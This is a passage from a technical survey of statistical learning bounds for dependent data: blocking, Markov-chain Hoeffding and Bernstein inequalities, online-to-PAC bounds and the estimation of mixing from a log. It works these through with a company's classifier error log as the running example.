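The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity for μ independent points. For one fixed model this term is zero, because the expected shortfall over independent blocks is zero. The bound applies only if the failure probability δ exceeds 2(μ − 1)β(a), so a company with a log of fixed length can't make δ arbitrarily small without lengthening the blocks.

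Suppose λ = 0.9 and the company knows only that β(a) is at most 0.9ᵃ. With a = 100, there are μ = 50 blocks in each half. The mixing term is 0.0026, so δ′ is about 0.047 and the margin is 19.3 points. The upper limit on the error rate is 21.3%, compared with 3.2% for independent cases.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give a version that measures the complexity on the data instead of under the unknown distribution. It requires δ > 4(μ − 1)β(a) and has the margin 3√( ln(4/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a). On the company's log, this margin is 64 points before the complexity term is added.

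The block length involves a trade-off. Blocks of 50 would give a mixing term of 102%, and so no guarantee. Metakalard and colleagues advise choosing the shortest blocks that leave δ′ positive, which works for their large model classes because the complexity term is much larger than ln(1/δ′). This is poor advice for one fixed classifier, because the shortest permitted length, 75, gives a limit of 25.0%, whereas a length of 86 gives 20.6%.

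They improve on this by dropping blocks and keeping only every a-th case. This leaves n/a nearly independent cases, twice the number of blocks in each half. With a = 100 and two errors among the 100 cases kept, the company's limit falls to 14.3%. Single cases also have a simpler variance than blocks, so the margin can shrink when the model makes few errors. On 200,000 steps of a simulated linear system with coefficient 0.5, the margin on a squared loss of at most 36 fell from 3.31 with blocks to 0.63 with spaced cases.

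*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) claims that the classical VC bound holds for dependent data in exactly the same form, without correction. The log that contains one case copied 10,000 times is a counterexample. A single classifier with a true error rate of 50% has zero empirical risk on such a log half the time, and Lauer's formula then limits its error rate to 5.4% at δ = 0.05.

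The mistake is in the ghost-sample step, which uses a separate coin toss to set the sign of each difference between a real loss and a ghost loss. Each difference is symmetric on its own, but if all the real losses are copies of one another, they are all 0 or all 1, so the differences can't change sign separately. Lauer's 2026 paper with Metakalard uses mixing coefficients again.

### Using the chain directly

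If the data form a Markov chain, we can repair the factorisation line without cutting up the log. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved that Hoeffding's bound then needs only one extra factor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × ln(1/δ)/(2n) )

For a general chain, λ is the largest fraction of a deviation from the long-run average that can remain after one step. The effective sample size is n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so setting λ = 0 gives the IID bound.

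*A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (Kachaiev, 2026) gives a shorter proof that makes the repair easy to see. It compares the real chain with a repeat-or-redraw chain like the company's, which is the laziest chain with the same spectral gap. The expected value of the product of n exponentials is then at most a product of n factors, one per step, so the factorisation line still holds as an inequality. Each factor obeys Hoeffding's lemma with the exponent's variance term multiplied by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

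The table applies this to the company's 200 errors in 10,000 cases.

| λ | Average run of errors | Mixing time | Effective sample size | Limit, Hoeffding for chains | Limit, exact-rate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3,300 | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 | 530 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 102 | 136 | 50 | 19% | 9.6% |

At λ = 0.9, the direct route gives a limit of 7.3%, compared with 21.3% from blocks of 100. Both use the same log, so the 14-point difference comes from the proof technique. Blocking counts 100 cases as one observation, although at λ = 0.9 they carry about as much information as five independent ones. The blocks also have to be long enough for the β terms from all the gaps to add up to less than δ, which takes far longer than the correlation takes to fade. Using the exact β, 0.0392 × 0.9ᵃ, and the best block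 length would only lower the limit to 17.3%.

The last column comes from a tighter inequality that León and Perron proved in 2004 for reversible chains with finitely many states, including every ergodic two-state chain. As Kachaiev explains, it uses the exact rate at which large deviations become unlikely in the repeat-or-redraw chain, so it is the counterpart of the kl inequality for independent data. Solving it numerically for the company roughly halves the limit at λ = 0.9. At an error rate of 50%, though, the factor (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) in Hoeffding's version can't be improved, because Fan and colleagues show that the variance of the sum in a repeat-or-redraw chain is, in the long run, larger than for independent data by exactly this factor.

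The union bound applies as before. If the company picked the best of 1,000 classifiers and λ = 0.9 is valid for all of them, the limit rises from 7.3% to 11.7%.

The direct route has conditions of its own:

- The chain has to start in its long-run distribution. If the log began right after an error, a correction by Fan and colleagues raises the 7.3% to 10.1%.
- The loss has to be bounded. They give a chain in which every single loss follows a standard normal distribution and yet no finite factor is large enough.
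- The company has to know λ, or at least an upper limit on it, which is all that the proof requires. How to get one from data is a separate problem, which a later section covers.

Paulin extends the approach to chains that are not reversible by introducing a "pseudo spectral gap" computed from several steps at a time. The resulting bounds are weaker than those for independent data by a factor of roughly 1/gap. Fan and colleagues found a flaw in his proofs for general state spaces, which he has since corrected. He also proves a version of McDiarmid's inequality with constants proportional to the mixing time. A Rademacher proof uses independence in two steps, and this inequality removes the need for it in one of them, but not in the ghost-sample step.

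All these limits apply to the long-run error rate, which may differ greatly from the error rate in the next few hours. Lauer distinguishes the average risk, which suits a system that may be reset before use, from the conditional risk given everything observed so far, which suits forecasting. At λ = 0.99, if the log ends during a run of errors, the chance of an error 50 cases later is still 61%.

### Losses have to forget, inputs need not

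For a fixed model, every line of the proof is about the losses Zᵢ. The inputs appear only through them. If ρₖ is the correlation between losses k steps apart, then for a long log

variance of the average loss ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …)

This is the design effect again, with correlations over time in place of correlations within groups. In the two-state chain, ρₖ = λᵏ, so the bracket sums to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

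Suppose the company's inputs change very slowly because the same customer sends hundreds of similar cases in a row. If the classifier's errors come from random typing mistakes that are equally likely in every case, the losses are independent and the 3.2% limit holds. If the classifier fails on certain customers, the losses also change slowly and the limit may be near 19%. Losses can be dependent even if the cases arrive in random order, for example when a reviewer misunderstands the labelling rules for one day and produces a run of apparent errors.

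If the company takes λ from a chain whose state includes the inputs, the bound is therefore valid but could be looser than necessary, because λ may reflect dependence that does not affect the losses. Taking λ from the losses alone is riskier, because the formula then requires the losses themselves to form a Markov chain, and they may not do so even if the inputs do. Low correlation between losses is not enough either, for the same reason that the design effect could not simply replace n in Hoeffding's bound.

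Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, avoid both problems with an assumption about losses. The expected loss of any model in the class, given everything observed up to d steps ago, may fall below its risk by at most φ_d, which shrinks as d grows. They illustrate the difference with a loss made of an independent part plus a small multiple of a slowly changing part. The coefficient β(k) is the same however small the multiple is, whereas φ_d shrinks in proportion to it.

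If the company trains a model on the log, the dependence in the data matters again. The bound must cover every model the training might have produced, and some of those models may fail on the features that change slowly.

### Bounds from online learning

Abélès and colleagues use their assumption in a different kind of proof, which builds on a 2023 method by Lugosi and Neu. It imagines a game in which a player, at each step, picks a distribution over models and then sees the next case. The cost of a model at that step is its loss on the case minus its risk. The player's regret is the player's total cost minus the total cost of the model that the company actually trained. Rearranging the definitions gives

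R(h) − R̂(h) = regret/n − (player's average cost)

The player exists only in the proof, so it doesn't matter that it would need to know the true risk. When the data are independent, the player's expected cost given the past is zero because it chooses before seeing each case, so the costs are martingale differences. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality then bounds the average cost, and known results on online learning bound the regret.

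Dependent data break this argument, because the past helps to predict the next case and the expected cost is no longer zero. Abélès and colleagues make the player work with information that is d steps old. The expected shortfall at each step is then at most φ_d, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + regret/n + φ_d + √( 2d ln(1/δ) / n )

The delay also increases the regret, so the bound behaves as if the sample size were n/d. For one fixed classifier the regret is zero, because the player can pick that classifier every time. With φ_d = 0.9ᵈ and the best delay, d = 38, the company's limit is 18.9%, a small improvement on the 20.6% that blocking gave at best under the comparable assumption. The proof still splits the sequence into spaced subsequences, as Yu did. The greater advantage is that φ_d adds to the margin instead of using up δ, so the company can choose any failure probability.

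*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) reached a similar bound at about the same time without the delay. It compares the player's choice at one step with the cost of that choice several steps later, when the data depend less on the past. This requires the player's distribution over models to change little from one step to the next, and a small change in a case or a model to produce only a small change in loss. The paper shows that a standard player, which gives more weight to models with lower past costs, meets the first condition. The second is more restrictive. With continuous inputs, the zero-one loss fails it because that loss jumps from 0 to 1, so the company couldn't use this bound for its error rate.

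Both results remove a limitation of earlier work. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008), also by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, covers only training algorithms whose output changes little when one training case changes. The online route places any such requirement on the imaginary player, so the company can train its model with any algorithm.

Abélès and colleagues describe their condition on φ_d as a slight relaxation of β-mixing, while Chatterjee and colleagues call it much stronger. Neither assumption implies the other. The φ_d condition is weaker in that it concerns only expected losses, and only in one direction, whereas β(k) covers every event. It is stronger in that it must hold after every possible past, whereas β(k) is an average over pasts. A rare state with a very long memory can therefore make φ_d large while hardly affecting β(k).

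The delay multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of PAC-Bayes bounds by the number of steps it takes for dependence on past data to fade. The bound by Chatterjee and colleagues instead adds a separate term for dependence, which is an advantage when the divergence is large, as it usually is for a neural network.

### Replacing unknown coefficients with observed quantities

Every bound so far contains λ, β or φ, which nobody can read directly from a log. *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2025) keeps the alternating blocks but derives a bound from quantities measured on the data. That bound still contains the mixing coefficients, which analysts set "largely based on plausibility" when the process is unknown.

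*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids mixing coefficients and spectral gaps. Its method is for processes that restart from time to time, independently of everything before. The stretches between restarts, called cycles, are independent and have the same distribution, whatever happens inside them. The cycles therefore split the log into independent groups of random length. A service that clears its queue and memory every night might restart in this sense, even if the process within a day is not Markov. In the two-state chain, every correct case is a restart, because what follows depends only on that case being correct.

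The margin depends on the squared lengths of the observed cycles, so a few long cycles widen it more than many short ones. If the average cycle has m cases, the effective sample size is of order n/m. Banerjee and Alquier prove that no method can improve on this order for all processes with that average cycle length.

One term in their bound, the contribution of cycles longer than a chosen cutoff, still depends on the unknown distribution. If long cycles are exponentially rare, this term shrinks much faster than the rest of the margin. Dropping it then gives a limit that is reliable for large n but has no exact guarantee at 10,000 cases. If very long cycles are more common, the term may be at least as large as the rest of the margin. A classifier that gets stuck for a week once every few years could produce a log with only short cycles, and the observed part of the margin would then be far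 too small.

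## When dependence multiplies the data needed and when it only delays learning

Under the bound for Markov chains with λ = 0.9, the company's 10,000 cases count as about 530 independent ones. A million cases would count as about 53,000, so the company needs 19 times as much data as it would with independent cases, however long its log is. In other results, a slowly mixing process has to run for longer before the guarantee applies, but after this waiting period the error shrinks as fast as it would with independent data.

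### Blocks with Bernstein's inequality

Part of the penalty in the blocking method comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each term. Blocks of k cases always give the margin for n/k cases, even if all n cases are independent.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, apply it to the sums of independent blocks. Suppose each case contributes a term with mean zero and size at most b, and let S be the sum of one block. With probability at least 1 − δ,

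average of all n terms ≤ 2√( (E[S²]/k) × ln(1/δ)/n ) + 4bk ln(1/δ)/(3n)

If the cases are independent, E[S²]/k equals σ², the variance of a single case, so k drops out of the first term. k remains in the second term, which depends on the range of a block, but that term shrinks as 1/n, faster than the first term's 1/√n.

For the company, each term is the risk minus the loss on one case, so b = 1. At a true error rate of 2%, σ² is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The table shows the margins in percentage points at δ = 0.05, for independent data and for blocks of 100.

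| Cases | Variance term | Block term | Bernstein, blocks | Bernstein, no blocks | Hoeffding, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 3.99 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 12.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 680,000 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.059 | 1.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.39 |

The two terms are equal at about 680,000 cases. Below that number the block term is larger, and above it the blocks soon add almost nothing to the margin. With Hoeffding's inequality, the blocks make the margin ten times as large at every sample size.

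The block term equals the variance term at n = 4b²k² ln(1/δ)/(9σ²), so doubling the block length k quadruples the number of cases needed before the variance term is the larger. Ziemann and colleagues state a condition on n that grows only linearly with k. If its unstated constant were 1, about 15,000 cases would satisfy it, but the block term would still be almost seven times the variance term.

*Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences* (2025) also writes its bounds as the IID bound plus a term for dependence. Such a term merely delays learning if it shrinks faster than the IID bound, but not every such term does.

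Real dependence also affects the variance term. In the two-state chain at λ = 0.9, E[S²]/k is about 17 times σ² for blocks of 100 and approaches 19 times σ² as the blocks get longer. Bernstein's inequality therefore reduces the eventual increase in the data needed from a factor of 100 to a factor of 17. For a fixed classifier, no better proof can remove the remaining factor, because the average loss does vary that much between logs.

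### Why the noise in a regression can act as if it were independent

The results that remove even this factor concern a different quantity, the excess risk, which is how much worse a fitted model predicts than the best model in its class. Most of these results use the square loss, the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

Suppose the company predicts how long a case will take, Y, from a single feature X, and the true relation is Y = θX + W, where W is noise. The least-squares estimate of θ has the error

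θ̂ − θ = (sum of all XₜWₜ) / (sum of all Xₜ²)

If the noise is a martingale difference, meaning it has mean zero given the current input and everything before it, then the expected value of XₛWₛ × XₜWₜ is zero for s earlier than t, because Wₜ has mean zero given the other three factors. The variance of the numerator is therefore the sum of the variances of its n terms, as it would be for independent data, however slowly the inputs change.

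Slow mixing can harm the estimate only by making the denominator too small. If X stays near zero for a long stretch of the log, the denominator is far below its expected value and the estimate is poor. Once the log is long enough to make this unlikely, the excess risk is about the noise variance divided by n. A denominator above its expected value does no harm, so the proof only has to show that the denominator is unlikely to be far too small, which is easier than bounding it on both sides.

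The argument depends on realisability, meaning that the model class contains the true conditional expectation of Y given the past. If the true relation is curved and the company fits a straight line, the line is always too low in some range of X. If the inputs stay in that range for 100 cases, the residuals have a positive average throughout, and past inputs help to predict them. The products XₜWₜ are then correlated, and the penalty again multiplies the variance.

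Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues showed in *Learning Without Mixing* (2018) that slower mixing can even help. They estimate the coefficient θ in the system Xₜ₊₁ = θXₜ + noise from a single run of T steps. For θ between 0 and 1 and a long enough run, the error in the estimate is of order √((1 − θ) ln(1/δ)/T) with probability at least 1 − δ. If θ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the system forgets about ten times more slowly, yet the error falls by a factor of about three. At θ = 1 the system never settles into a long-run distribution, and the error shrinks even faster, as 1/T.

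This happens because noise accumulates in a system that forgets slowly. The states become larger relative to the fresh noise at each step, and larger states make θ easier to estimate. Predictions don't improve in the same way, because the prediction error is the error in θ multiplied by the state. The smaller error in θ and the larger state nearly cancel, so the expected squared prediction error remains of the order of the noise variance divided by T.

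*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) defines "learning-without-mixing" as an error rate whose constant is much smaller than the mixing time. The rate of Simchowitz and colleagues meets this definition because it gets no worse when mixing slows down.

### Conditions for nonlinear models

*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) extends the argument to nonlinear regression. It assumes realisability, martingale noise, the square loss and a bounded model class. It also requires dependence to fade over time, though possibly more slowly than exponentially.

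Their remaining condition, trajectory hypercontractivity, excludes models whose mistakes are concentrated on very rare inputs. Let f be the difference between a candidate model and the truth. The condition requires constants C and α, with α between 1 and 2, such that

average of f⁴ ≤ C × (average of f²)^α

where the averages are expected values along the whole sequence. Suppose a candidate is off by 1 on a fraction p of inputs and correct elsewhere. Both averages equal p, so at α = 2 the constant C must be at least 1/p. A log that happens to miss those inputs can't distinguish the candidate from the truth, and a small p makes this more likely. If the inputs take finitely many values and the rarest has probability p, then C = 1/p is enough for every model class.

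Every bounded class satisfies the condition at α = 1, but dependence still multiplies the error in that case. For any α above 1, mixing affects only the waiting period, provided that dependence fades fast enough and C stays bounded.

The guaranteed waiting period can be very long. At α = 2, the term that contains the mixing is at most

(number of candidates) × exp( −T/(8CD) )

for models that differ from the truth by at most 1. Here D measures dependence and ranges from 1 for independent data to the order of T² for a single copied case. Take inputs that repeat with probability 0.9 and are otherwise redrawn, with a probability of 2% for the rarest one. The mixing time is 13 steps, C is 50 and D is about 720. With 1,000 candidates, the term falls below 1/T only after about 6.5 million steps. The constants in such proofs are pessimistic, so learning probably reaches the IID rate much earlier,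 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for the company's 10,000 cases.

The 2024 paper by Ziemann and colleagues drops the realisability assumption for convex classes, in which any weighted average of two models is also in the class. It again uses blocks and Bernstein's inequality, but a union bound over many models could bring the factor k back. The variance term is small for models that differ little from the best one on average, but the block term may stay large because these models can still differ greatly from it on a few inputs.

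They therefore require a model's extreme differences to shrink as its average difference shrinks. Finite classes, smooth functions and many models with a fixed number of parameters meet this requirement. For d parameters, the main term of the excess risk is then a variance times (d + ln(1/δ))/n. If the model is wrong, this variance still includes the correlations among its residuals and, in the worst case, can be as large as the mixing time implies.

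Even a process that mixes quickly can have a long waiting period. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) studies binary sequences in which each symbol may depend on the last d symbols. The amount of data needed depends on the rarest pattern, so the hardest cases include sources with almost no memory. If the symbols are independent with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the rarest pattern of 16 symbols has a probability of one in 2.3 million. The paper concludes that checking all the transition probabilities is infeasible at realistic sequence lengths once d exceeds about 16 to 20.

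### What no algorithm can avoid

Lower bounds show which penalties come from the data rather than the proof. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with d features and noise variance σ², using data from a Markov chain with mixing time τ. It splits the excess risk into a part due to noise and a part due to the algorithm's starting point.

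If the noise may depend on the input in any way, every algorithm has a noise error of at least order τσ²d/T on some problem. With independent data the order is σ²d/T, so a mixing time τ of 100 can require 100 times as much data. The proof constructs two chains that have different best models but probably produce the same log. When the logs are the same, no algorithm can use them to determine which model to fit. In this setting, no method improves on keeping one case in every τ and discarding the rest by more than logarithmic factors.

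If the noise is independent of the inputs, an algorithm can reach the IID order σ²d/T, again up to logarithmic factors. Whatever the noise, dependence still slows the exponential decay of the error from the starting point by a factor of τ, so the waiting period remains.

The amount of data needed also depends on the algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the model a little after each case. Bresler and colleagues show that plain SGD with a constant step size needs more data by a factor of τ even when the noise is independent, whereas a parallel version avoids this increase. If the noise depends on the inputs, plain SGD may never converge to the best model. A company that trains with plain SGD on cases in order of arrival may therefore need more data than these least-squares results suggest.

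Experience replay trains on stored past examples instead of only the latest one. For one family of slowly changing Gaussian inputs, it reduced the penalty for dependence from scaling with the mixing time τ to scaling with √τ.

A more recent lower bound concerns only the waiting period. In *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes*, Kumar, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) train a model to convert runs of one Markov process into runs of another, such as one person's brain recordings into another's. Their upper bound on the squared error scales as K/m, where m is the number of observed transitions and K is a mixing time at a strict tolerance. They call the dependence on mixing unavoidable.

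They prove that a minimum log length, m ≥ (τ/3) ln(1/(2πδ)), is unavoidable even when the class contains the truth. A shorter log may contain no data from the region where two candidate models differ. At δ = 0.05 this minimum is only about 0.4τ, and it doesn't increase with the accuracy required. This bound therefore leaves open whether the error could shrink as 1/m after a long enough wait.

### Many short sequences instead of one long one

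If the data contain many independent sequences, the process within each one need not mix at all. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied linear regression with d features and m sequences of T cases each. If m is at least of order d, the worst-case excess risk is of order d/(mT), as it would be for mT independent cases. With fewer sequences, the risk can be larger by a factor of about d/m.

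Suppose the company fits a regression with 50 features. Ten cases from each of 1,000 customers would be about as informative as 10,000 independent cases. With 500 cases from each of 20 hospitals, the error could be about 2.5 times as large as with independent cases, ignoring constants. The earlier design effects for these groupings were 5.5 and 26. They differ from the regression results because they describe correlated losses of a fixed classifier, while the regression result allows correlated inputs but requires martingale noise. If each customer also has their own tendency to take longer than the features predict, the noise is correlated within customers and the favourable rate no longer applies.

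*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the result beyond the square loss to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Simply treating each sequence as one data point gives an effective sample size of m. If the sequences mix, blocking raises this to mT divided by the mixing time. The paper's method reaches mT for a broad range of models.

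They begin with the simple proof. It bounds the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the fitted and true distributions of a whole sequence. This distance shrinks as 1/m. Near the true parameters, it is approximately

¼ × (Fisher information of a sequence) × (parameter error)²

where the Fisher information measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the parameter. If every step adds some information, the Fisher information grows in proportion to T. Dividing by it leaves a squared parameter error of order 1/(mT).

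This method also requires the class to contain the true distribution. Shekhtman and colleagues apply it to four kinds of model, including mixtures of Markov chains and a simplified attention model for sequences. They also point out that the waiting periods in the earlier nonlinear results can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### Replacing averages, adding physics and learning local rules

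Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, avoids the multiplication without assuming that the model is correct. He replaces the average training loss with the largest one. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases. Then the loss on a new case is at most the largest training loss plus L times the distance to the nearest training case. To estimate that distance, the proof compares each case in the log with the nearest case at least τ steps before it. The two terms that account for dependence and chance are

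φ(τ) + (largest distance) × e ln(1/δ)/(n − τ)

where φ(τ) is a stricter mixing coefficient than β(τ), because it allows for the worst possible past. For n = 10,000, τ = 100, λ = 0.9 and a largest distance of 1, they add less than 0.1 percentage points.

The company still couldn't use this bound for its classifier, because the classifier makes errors, so its largest loss is 1, and the zero-one loss jumps instead of changing gradually. Maurer allows for a small fraction of outliers, but the bound is meant for models with almost no training error. The bound also requires data that are effectively low-dimensional, since otherwise the nearest earlier case is far away. The company can at least measure this distance on its own log.

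Knowledge of physics can speed up learning from dependent data. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, penalise models that violate a known differential equation. Their bound on the excess risk has a slow term, which shrinks as T to a power between −1 and 0, and a fast term, which shrinks as 1/T. The slow term is proportional to a power of the amount by which the true system violates the equation. If the system obeys the equation exactly, only the 1/T term remains after a waiting period. The physical knowledge improves the exponent, but realisability and martingale noise are still what protect against slow mixing.

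In some problems the rule to be learned is local, so the process doesn't have to visit all its typical states. In *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a network of Gaussian variables that update one at a time, each depending directly on at most d others. Their algorithm looks for short windows in which one variable changes between two updates of another, and tests whether the change affected the other variable. The length of the run it needs to recover the network doesn't depend on the mixing time. Shen and colleagues say the constants make the algorithm impractical. They also give a version that depends on the mixing time but needs less data when mixing is fast.

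### Which rate applies to a given log

The company should keep the limits for dependent losses, such as 7.3% at λ = 0.9, for the error rate of its fixed classifier. Realisability doesn't help here, because nothing is being learned and the losses themselves are correlated.

If the company instead fits a regression, it should first check whether the model class is well specified, meaning that the residuals can't be predicted from the current input and everything before it. Adding recent inputs or outcomes as features can sometimes fix a model that fails this condition. If the residuals stay predictable, the company should plan for a loss of up to the full mixing time, since the lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid it in general.

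The results also depend on the loss. Those for a single log need the square loss, and the extension to maximum likelihood needs many independent sequences. Neither uses a fitted model's low excess risk to bound its zero-one error rate.

The company must then judge whether its log is past the waiting period, which the Bernstein calculation can roughly estimate. With 10,000 cases, σ² = 0.0196 and δ = 0.05, the block term is the smaller term only if blocks contain 12 or fewer cases. At λ = 0.5, blocks of 12 are long enough to keep the mixing term below 1%. At λ = 0.9, blocks need about 50 cases to keep it below the permitted 5%, and the crossing point for blocks of 50 is about 170,000 cases. Until the log is that long, a proof of the IID rate for large n doesn't justify using the IID margin.

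## Estimating dependence and testing the assumptions from data

The earlier limits for Markov chains require a known λ, but the company has only its log. If it assumes λ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, it reports a limit of 4.1% instead of 7.3%, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. It can estimate λ from the log, but that estimate needs its own margin of error.

### Estimating λ from runs of errors

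If the outcomes form the two-state chain, then λ = 1 − a − b, where a is the probability that a correct case follows an error and b is the probability that an error follows a correct case. A lower limit on a therefore gives an upper limit on λ.

Each run of errors ends once, so we can estimate a by dividing the number of runs by the number of errors. With 20 runs and 200 errors, the estimate is 10%. A standard binomial interval puts a above 6.2% with 97.5% confidence, so λ is at most 0.94. The interval uses half of the company's 5% failure probability and leaves the other half for the bound.

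| True λ | Runs of errors in the log | Upper limit on λ | Error limit, λ known | Error limit, λ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.58 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.94 | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.999 | 19% | 57% |

The intervals are approximate because they treat the number of errors as fixed. The log in the last row has 10,000 cases but only two examples of how a run ends, so it provides little evidence about how long runs can last.

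### A bound with an estimated spectral gap

*Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2026) covers chains with any finite number of states. Its bound uses Paulin's pseudo-spectral gap γ, which is the largest value of g(k)/k over all k. Here g(k) is the spectral gap of the chain that takes k steps backwards and then k steps forwards.

The gap for k = 1 can be zero even when a chain mixes quickly, so one step is not always enough. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, give an example in which state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or to itself with equal probability. The chain can enter state 2 only from state 1, so stepping back and then forward from state 2 always returns to state 2, and the gap for k = 1 is therefore zero.

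Karagulyan and Alquier's proof follows the PAC-Bayes proof for independent data, but replaces Hoeffding's lemma with Paulin's version of Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed s between 0 and n/10, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

average risk under ρ ≤ average empirical risk under ρ + 2s(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10s) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) )/(sγ)

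For the best of M models and a good choice of s, the margin is about

√( 8 ln(M/δ) / (nγ) )

so nγ acts as an effective sample size. In the two-state chain γ = 1 − λ², which is 0.19 at λ = 0.9, and nγ is 1,900. This figure isn't comparable with the 530 from the Hoeffding bound for chains, because the constants in the two formulas differ. With a correction that the theorem requires at this sample size, the company's limit is 14.9%, twice the 7.3% from the Hoeffding bound. Even for independent cases it is 7.2% instead of 3.2%.

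Much of this excess arises because the proof replaces the variance of the loss with 1. For one fixed classifier, the variance is R(1 − R), where R is the true error rate. If we keep this variance in the proof and solve for R, the limit falls from 14.9% to 6.3%. Karagulyan and Alquier say that a better variance term would tighten their bounds.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain and that each label depends only on its own input. A reviewer who mislabels cases for a whole day would violate the second assumption.

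To estimate γ, they use a method by Wolfer and Kontorovich that counts how often each state follows each other state, builds a transition matrix from the counts and computes its round-trip gaps for k up to a cutoff. They tested the result on simulated chains with 4 to 100 states and logs of 10 to 10,000 observations. Each chain was a weighted mixture of an independent sequence and a slow chain that leaves two of its states with probabilities of only 1% and 0.1% per step.

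The bound was vacuous for short logs, whether it used the true or the estimated γ. For longer logs, both versions were informative and nearly equal, except when γ was very small. In that case, the bound became unreliable.

However, the simulations include few slow chains. If the slow chain has weight t, γ is at least 1 − t². The weights rose in steps of 0.05, so γ was at least 0.0975 in every chain except the one with t = 1.

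The simulations are also better evidence for the estimator than for the guarantee. The guarantee includes a term for the chance that the estimate of γ is off by more than a fraction ε, and the upper limit on this chance depends on two unknowns, γ itself and the long-run probability of the rarest state. In the simulations ε was 0.1/n^(1/3), or about 0.005 for 10,000 observations, which puts this limit above 100% for any plausible value of its unstated constant.

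The guarantee also requires γ to be at least n^(−a) for some chosen a. The simulations used a = 0.1, so γ had to be at least 0.40 at n = 10,000. Choosing a = 0.5 would lower this minimum to 0.01 and widen the margin by only about 0.5%.

### Infinitely many states

If a chain has infinitely many states, their long-run probabilities have no positive minimum, so the estimator's guarantee becomes vacuous. Any log, however long, misses some states entirely, and it can't show whether the chain would get stuck in one of them or for how long.

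An assumption about the form of the process can fill this gap. Karagulyan and Alquier give the example Uₜ = aUₜ₋₁ + noise, with standard normal noise and a between −1 and 1. Here γ = 1 − a², which is one divided by the variance of U, so the company could estimate γ from the average of U². The rare large values of U are no longer a problem, because the same equation applies to them.

The guarantee is still weak at realistic sample sizes. Removing the unknown γ from the error of the estimate relies on the assumption that γ is at least n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 cases. The correction then multiplies the last term of the bound by about 36. If the company is willing to assume that γ is at least 0.1, it would do better to put 0.1 directly into the bound, which multiplies that term by only 10 compared with independent data.

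### How much data the worst-case mixing time needs

Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*, prove that no estimator can avoid the problem of rare states, even when there are only two states. Two chains, each with a common state and a rare state, show why. In the first, every step lands in the rare state with a small probability p, whatever came before. The second is the same except that from the rare state it stays or leaves with equal probability. Their spectral gaps are 1 and about 1/2, respectively. A log that starts in the common state and has fewer than 1/(4p) steps has a probability of at least 3/4 of never reaching the rare state, in which case no method can distinguish the two chains.

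For reversible chains, whose long-run behaviour has the same probabilities forwards and backwards, the spectral gap can be estimated from about 1/(π* × gap) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where π* is the long-run probability of the rarest state. Wolfer and Kontorovich's estimator also works for non-reversible chains, but its guarantee requires about 1/(π*γ³) steps, where γ is the pseudo-spectral gap, which replaces the spectral gap for these chains. *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* (2022) reduces this to about 1/(π*γ), again up to logarithmic factors.

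Suppose the company's state is the last ten yes-or-no outcomes. There are then 1,024 possible states, and the rarest has probability at most 1/1,024. At γ = 0.1, the older guarantee requires at least a million cases and the newer one at least 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

A good estimate of the gap still leaves the mixing time uncertain. For a reversible chain,

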